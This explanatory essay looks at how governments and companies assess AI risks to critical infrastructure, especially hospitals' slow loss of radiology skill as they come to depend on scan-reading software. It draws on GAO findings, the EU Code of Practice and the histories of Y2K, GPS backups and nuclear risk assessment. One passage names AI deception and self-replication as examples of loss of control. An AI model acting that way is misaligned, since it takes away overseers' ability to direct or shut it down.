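This was partly because the agencies had 90 days and little data. Most said they had followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that didn't call for estimates of how likely each risk was. The results therefore don't prove that the agencies couldn't estimate likelihood. An agency could also have met all six criteria with bad guesses, because GAO checked only whether each element was present.

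Official guidance also sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or implementation. The slow risk to the hypothetical scan service fits none of these, because it comes from radiologists retiring while the software works as designed and nobody attacks it.

DHS agreed to improve its guidance and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. But President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, days before a second round of assessments was due, and in March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy. Officials had until 15 September 2025 to complete the review, according to Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open. DHS had told GAO that no agency could develop a new sector assessment until the review was over, and DHS now expected to finish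 the guidance by 31 March 2027, two years later than planned.

The department's infrastructure agency, CISA, published a new strategy on 26 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, CISA will help the White House develop a national register that quantifies infrastructure risks, which could fill the gap that GAO found. But CISA also plans to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning preparation for disruption from any cause. Staff who start from known enemies are unlikely to give high priority to risks that no enemy causes, such as the retirement of radiologists.

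### Specialists without an agreed method

The agencies would have had no established method to use even with more time and a better template. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be, and had no settled view on which kind of diagram suits which risk or how often to update the results.

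Some of the problems are mathematical. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most modellers assume that the quantities are independent, though an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. Modellers also cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so many of their totals are better treated as minimum estimates, which can help people rank remedies but can't show that a system is safe.

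Checking the results is harder still. Insurers can compare a model of flood losses with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk modellers study have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers can validate such a model only against the outcomes it is meant to help avoid.

They suggest partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones change the result, or test one step of a model in a trial. Several teams can also build different models of the same risk. Suppose one model puts the scan service's expected loss at £1 million a year and another at £10 million, but in both, keeping a training post prevents more harm than a better contract with supplier B. The managers would then know to consider the training post first, but not whether it is worth its cost.

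Because experts are scarce, some researchers have asked language models to stand in for them. The workshop participants wanted to test this idea, though some worried that it was new and unproven. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that the method is circular, since AI would help estimate the danger of AI. Using it to assess a society's dependence on AI would also add to that dependence.

The paper covers catastrophic misuse of AI through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as some of the risk of losing control of AI. Jackson and colleagues leave out other risks, such as job losses, but note that some of the same questions of method may arise there. The risks they cover at least tend to involve identifiable events. If specialists can't agree on how to model a cyberattack, it is not surprising that they have no standard way to model a profession's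 loss of skill over thirty years.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to identify the systemic risks from each model, write scenarios, estimate the risks, and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must act to reduce them and then assess them again. It must complete this process before putting a model on the market and repeat it when circumstances change enough.

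According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

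A conscientious company could count slow dependence as a risk under the Code. Signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks, and an assessor who did so for scan-reading software would soon ask what happens to the human readers. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which would even fit managers who dare not switch off their software because nobody else can read the scans. But its examples, such as deception and self-replication, concern the AI's behaviour rather than people's loss of skill.

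Other parts of the Code make it easy to leave out slow dependence. When signatories review whether their procedures are adequate, they must consider how their models will be used over the next 12 months. The safety chapter applies to general-purpose models, so a firm that makes only scan software has no duties under it. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, but a hospital can come to depend on ordinary software.

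Each company also assesses only the risks from its own models. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of a country's hospitals, and any four could quickly take over from the other. Each company could truthfully report that the hospitals would survive losing its model, even if they could not survive losing all five. The Code allows companies to assess slow dependence but doesn't clearly require it, and they couldn't assess it properly by working separately.

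### Testing the usual explanations

People who study these risks give several reasons for the lack of evidence, and some are more convincing than others.

One reason the field is still immature is that nobody has agreed on what to measure. Even the Polish and Norwegian studies of colonoscopy used different measures. Specialists could settle on a common test of skill fairly quickly if someone brought them together. Agreeing on how to measure human influence would be much harder, because the disagreement is partly about values. A patient who wants the fastest accurate diagnosis would judge the same hospital differently from one who wants a person to answer for the diagnosis.

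Another reason is that researchers have no comparison society, such as a second Britain that kept its human scan readers. This problem may get worse. Jackson and colleagues note that as attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will find it harder to learn what attacks without it would have looked like. Researchers will have the same difficulty with hospitals. Governments could preserve some comparisons by introducing software in different regions at different times, although radiologists who move between regions would make the results less clear. Researchers would also learn little about effects that the whole country shares, such as young doctors deciding that radiology has no future.

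The field lacks base rates, or figures for how often similar harms have happened before. This is a real obstacle to assessing permanent losses of human influence, but for lost skills the figures are missing partly because nobody has counted. Many occupations have already handed work to machines. Historians could sample these occupations and record how often the old skill disappeared and whether anyone later needed it. They would have to choose the sample before looking at the outcomes, or they would mostly pick famous disasters.

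Researchers also complain that AI changes faster than they can study it. Bastani and colleagues, for example, published results in 2025 about a model from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* says this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. The speed of change is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know how often a particular model makes mistakes. It matters less for measuring what people can do unaided, because that test can stay the same when the software changes. If researchers had begun following a group of radiologists in 2020, the results would still be useful however many times the hospitals had changed suppliers.

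AI companies hold only some of the data the field needs. They know how people use their products and how often the products fail, and the workshop participants worried that developers publicise successes more than failures. The participants suggested a neutral organisation to collect reports. NASA runs one for aviation because airlines were reluctant to report safety problems directly to their regulator. Participants also wanted legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith. But hospitals, professional bodies and governments hold the records of training posts, staff numbers and unaided performance, and they could start publishing them without permission from any AI company.

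### Nobody's thirty-year question

Someone would also have to collect and analyse these records for decades. The United States once had an agency that might have done part of the work. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. OTA published about 750 studies, including one in 1990 on how vulnerable the electricity system was to sabotage and natural disasters. Towards the end, it cost about $22 million a year. The office closed in September 1995 after a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, withdrew its funding. Critics said that OTA worked too slowly and duplicated what other agencies did.

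The closure is only part of the explanation. OTA mostly answered requests from congressional committees and then moved on to other subjects, so it might never have followed one profession for thirty years even if it had stayed open. GAO has carried out technology assessments since 2002, and Germany's parliament kept its own office of technology assessment. Around 2010, the German office published a thorough study of a long, widespread power cut and concluded that essential supplies would begin to collapse within days. Yet Germany has no established method for assessing the gradual loss of skill either. An office of this kind may be necessary, but it also needs a duty to repeat its measurements and funding that continues after elections.

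Responsibility in the United States may become more scattered. *Critical Infrastructure* (Humphreys, 2026), a report for Congress, describes a choice between restoring a national legal framework for cooperation with industry and handing core functions to the states, which would probably produce varied local arrangements. Different state policies could provide useful comparisons, but an official in one state would find it hard to see that hospitals in twenty others were relying on the same backup supplier.

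The workshop participants discussed an international body, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to compare and summarise independent risk models. They recognised that the climate panel's reliance on consensus has allowed governments that prefer low estimates to put pressure on it. AI companies and the countries where they are based would have similar reasons to keep estimates low.

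### What the Year 2000 repairs prevented

Even a well-funded body would find it hard to prove that it had done any good. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Organisations corrected them at a worldwide cost that the research company Gartner estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.

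The quiet New Year did little to settle the argument. Suppose an official in 1999 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the danger was serious, and that if it was, the repairs had a 90 per cent chance of preventing visible trouble (both figures invented). If there was no serious danger, a quiet New Year was certain. Once it had passed quietly, the chance that the danger had been serious was

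0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 per cent

so the official should hardly have changed her mind.

Sceptics have better evidence from countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent much less on repairs and also had few problems. The comparison is imperfect because some of those countries relied less on computers, and all of them could use corrected software that American and British customers had already paid for. It still suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

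The best evidence that some of the danger was real is the faults engineers found by setting computers' clocks forward, and the ones they missed. From January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until May. Anyone looking only for blackouts and grounded aircraft on New Year's Day would have missed it.

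Anyone who wants credit for preventing a harm therefore needs to collect evidence before fixing the problem. If the scan service rehearses without its software and staff read only 250 of 300 urgent scans, it should record that figure, train the staff, and rehearse again. If they then read all 300, the managers can show what the training achieved, even if the software never fails.

### A warning about GPS that officials accepted

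Sometimes an assessment persuades everyone and still leads to little action. In September 2001 the US Department of Transportation published a study by its Volpe Center of how far transport relied on GPS. The Volpe team warned that the signals were easy to disrupt, that users were losing their other means of navigation, and that critical services needed backups. The government's response went as follows:

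- In 2002 the transport secretary announced a plan to act on the recommendations.
- In 2004 a presidential directive made his department responsible for providing a backup, in coordination with DHS.
- In 2008 DHS chose eLoran, but two years later the government shut down the stations it would have used.
- In 2018 Congress required a land-based backup for GPS timing, if money was available.
- In 2021 the transport department reported on tests of 11 technologies and concluded that no single one would meet every need.
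- In 2024 it awarded about $7 million to nine companies for further trials.
- In 2025 the communications regulator opened an inquiry into alternatives to GPS.

Britain has allowed more than three years to build a national eLoran system, so the United States is very unlikely to have gone from an inquiry in 2025 to a working national backup in 2026. The main concern of the Volpe study is still unresolved after twenty-five years.

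Cost explains this better than a lack of evidence does, since successive governments accepted the assessment. The cost wasn't large compared with the risk. The $7 million the department awarded in 2024 equals about ten minutes of the loss that O'Connor and colleagues estimated for an outage. But one department would have to pay for a backup that would mostly benefit ports, phone companies and other users outside its budget. An official who put it off for a year was also unlikely to see a disaster that year.

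The delay may not have been a mistake. No long national outage has happened since 2001, some users have bought their own backups, and newer technologies may turn out to be better. If officials had accepted the risk for those reasons, the assessment would have worked as it should. Instead, they kept agreeing that the country needed a backup and didn't build one. An assessment is therefore more likely to lead to action if it names who should pay and sets a date by which they must either act or publicly explain why they won't.

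### How nuclear risk assessment matured

Nuclear engineers have done better, though it took them about twenty years and a serious accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated each reactor's chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. The Lewis review of 1978 criticised the study's margins of error and recommended that the regulator pay more attention to incidents in working reactors.

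One such incident had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misjudged how much water was in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, survived undamaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company, when they made that mistake in March 1979.

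The American industry then set up an institute to share such experience, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to analyse near misses systematically. For each one, analysts estimated how likely it was that further failures would have led to core damage. Their 1982 study of incidents from 1969 to 1979 put each reactor's yearly chance of severe core damage at between about 1 in 590 and 1 in 220, which was 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. The institute argued that this was much too high, but both sides could now argue about particular incidents.

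The same method would work for the scan service. Suppose ten hospitals keep records for five years, which gives 50 hospital-years (all figures are invented). In four outages the second supplier took over in time, and analysts judge that each outage had a 5 per cent chance of leaving urgent scans unread. In a fifth, both suppliers failed and the radiologists barely coped, so analysts put the chance at 30 per cent. The five near misses add up to 4 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.5 expected failures, or 1 per cent per hospital per year. Counting only disasters would have given an estimate of zero. The percentages are still judgements, but experts can usually judge an event that has just happened better than one they have to imagine.

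The regulator gradually made such analysis routine. In 1988 it asked the owners of every American nuclear plant to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. In 1990 it published detailed studies of five plants, with much wider uncertainty ranges than in 1975, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment throughout its work. The calculations improved over this period, but the field also had several practical advantages that the study of slow dependence mostly lacks.

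| Nuclear risk assessment | Slow dependence on AI |
|---|---|
| An agreed outcome, damage to the reactor core | Competing measures of skill and no agreed measure of influence |
| About a hundred American reactors of a few basic types | Thousands of workplaces, with software that changes often |
| Compulsory reports of minor incidents | Reports of outages in some sectors, but rarely of lost skill |
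| One regulator that could demand an assessment | Regulators of separate products, companies or industries |

Governments could copy the nuclear industry's compulsory reports and give one regulator the power to demand assessments, but they couldn't make hospitals as similar to one another as reactors are, or stop AI from changing for twenty years. Even mature assessment has limits. In 2011, a tsunami at Fukushima flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, and three cores melted. Assessors had paid much more attention to equipment failures inside plants than to floods from outside.

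### Whether only the slow harms lack methods

An engineer might reply that only part of the field is immature. People who assess sudden failures have event trees, fault trees and decades of records, and banks already have to plan for severe disruptions. On this view, only the slow losses of skill and influence still need methods, and calling the whole field immature gives managers an excuse to ignore the parts that work.

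Guidance on sudden failure can be quite practical. In 2026 CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers measure and charge for AI use. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, an attacker can use up an organisation's allowance with a flood of automated requests, locking out its staff even though the AI itself still works. The agencies recommend reserving capacity for the most important tasks, spreading work across several suppliers, and keeping manual fallbacks ready where critical infrastructure is involved. A hospital can follow this advice without waiting for better research.

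But this reply is too strong for sudden failures that involve AI. The American agencies mostly considered attacks and malfunctions, and none measured both likelihood and harm. Participants in the workshop, which covered similarly sudden dangers, found no agreed method. Methods are mature for generators, valves and other equipment whose faults engineers have recorded for decades, but much less mature for a language model that can make a convincing mistake after an update. Cost estimates also vary widely, as the studies of lost satellite navigation show.

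Assessors also cannot keep the slow harms separate, because the scan service's event tree already needs an up-to-date estimate of whether the radiologists can cope. The slow harms are easier to study in one respect, since a hospital could test its radiologists next week and again every year, while nobody can arrange a month without satellite navigation to see what happens.
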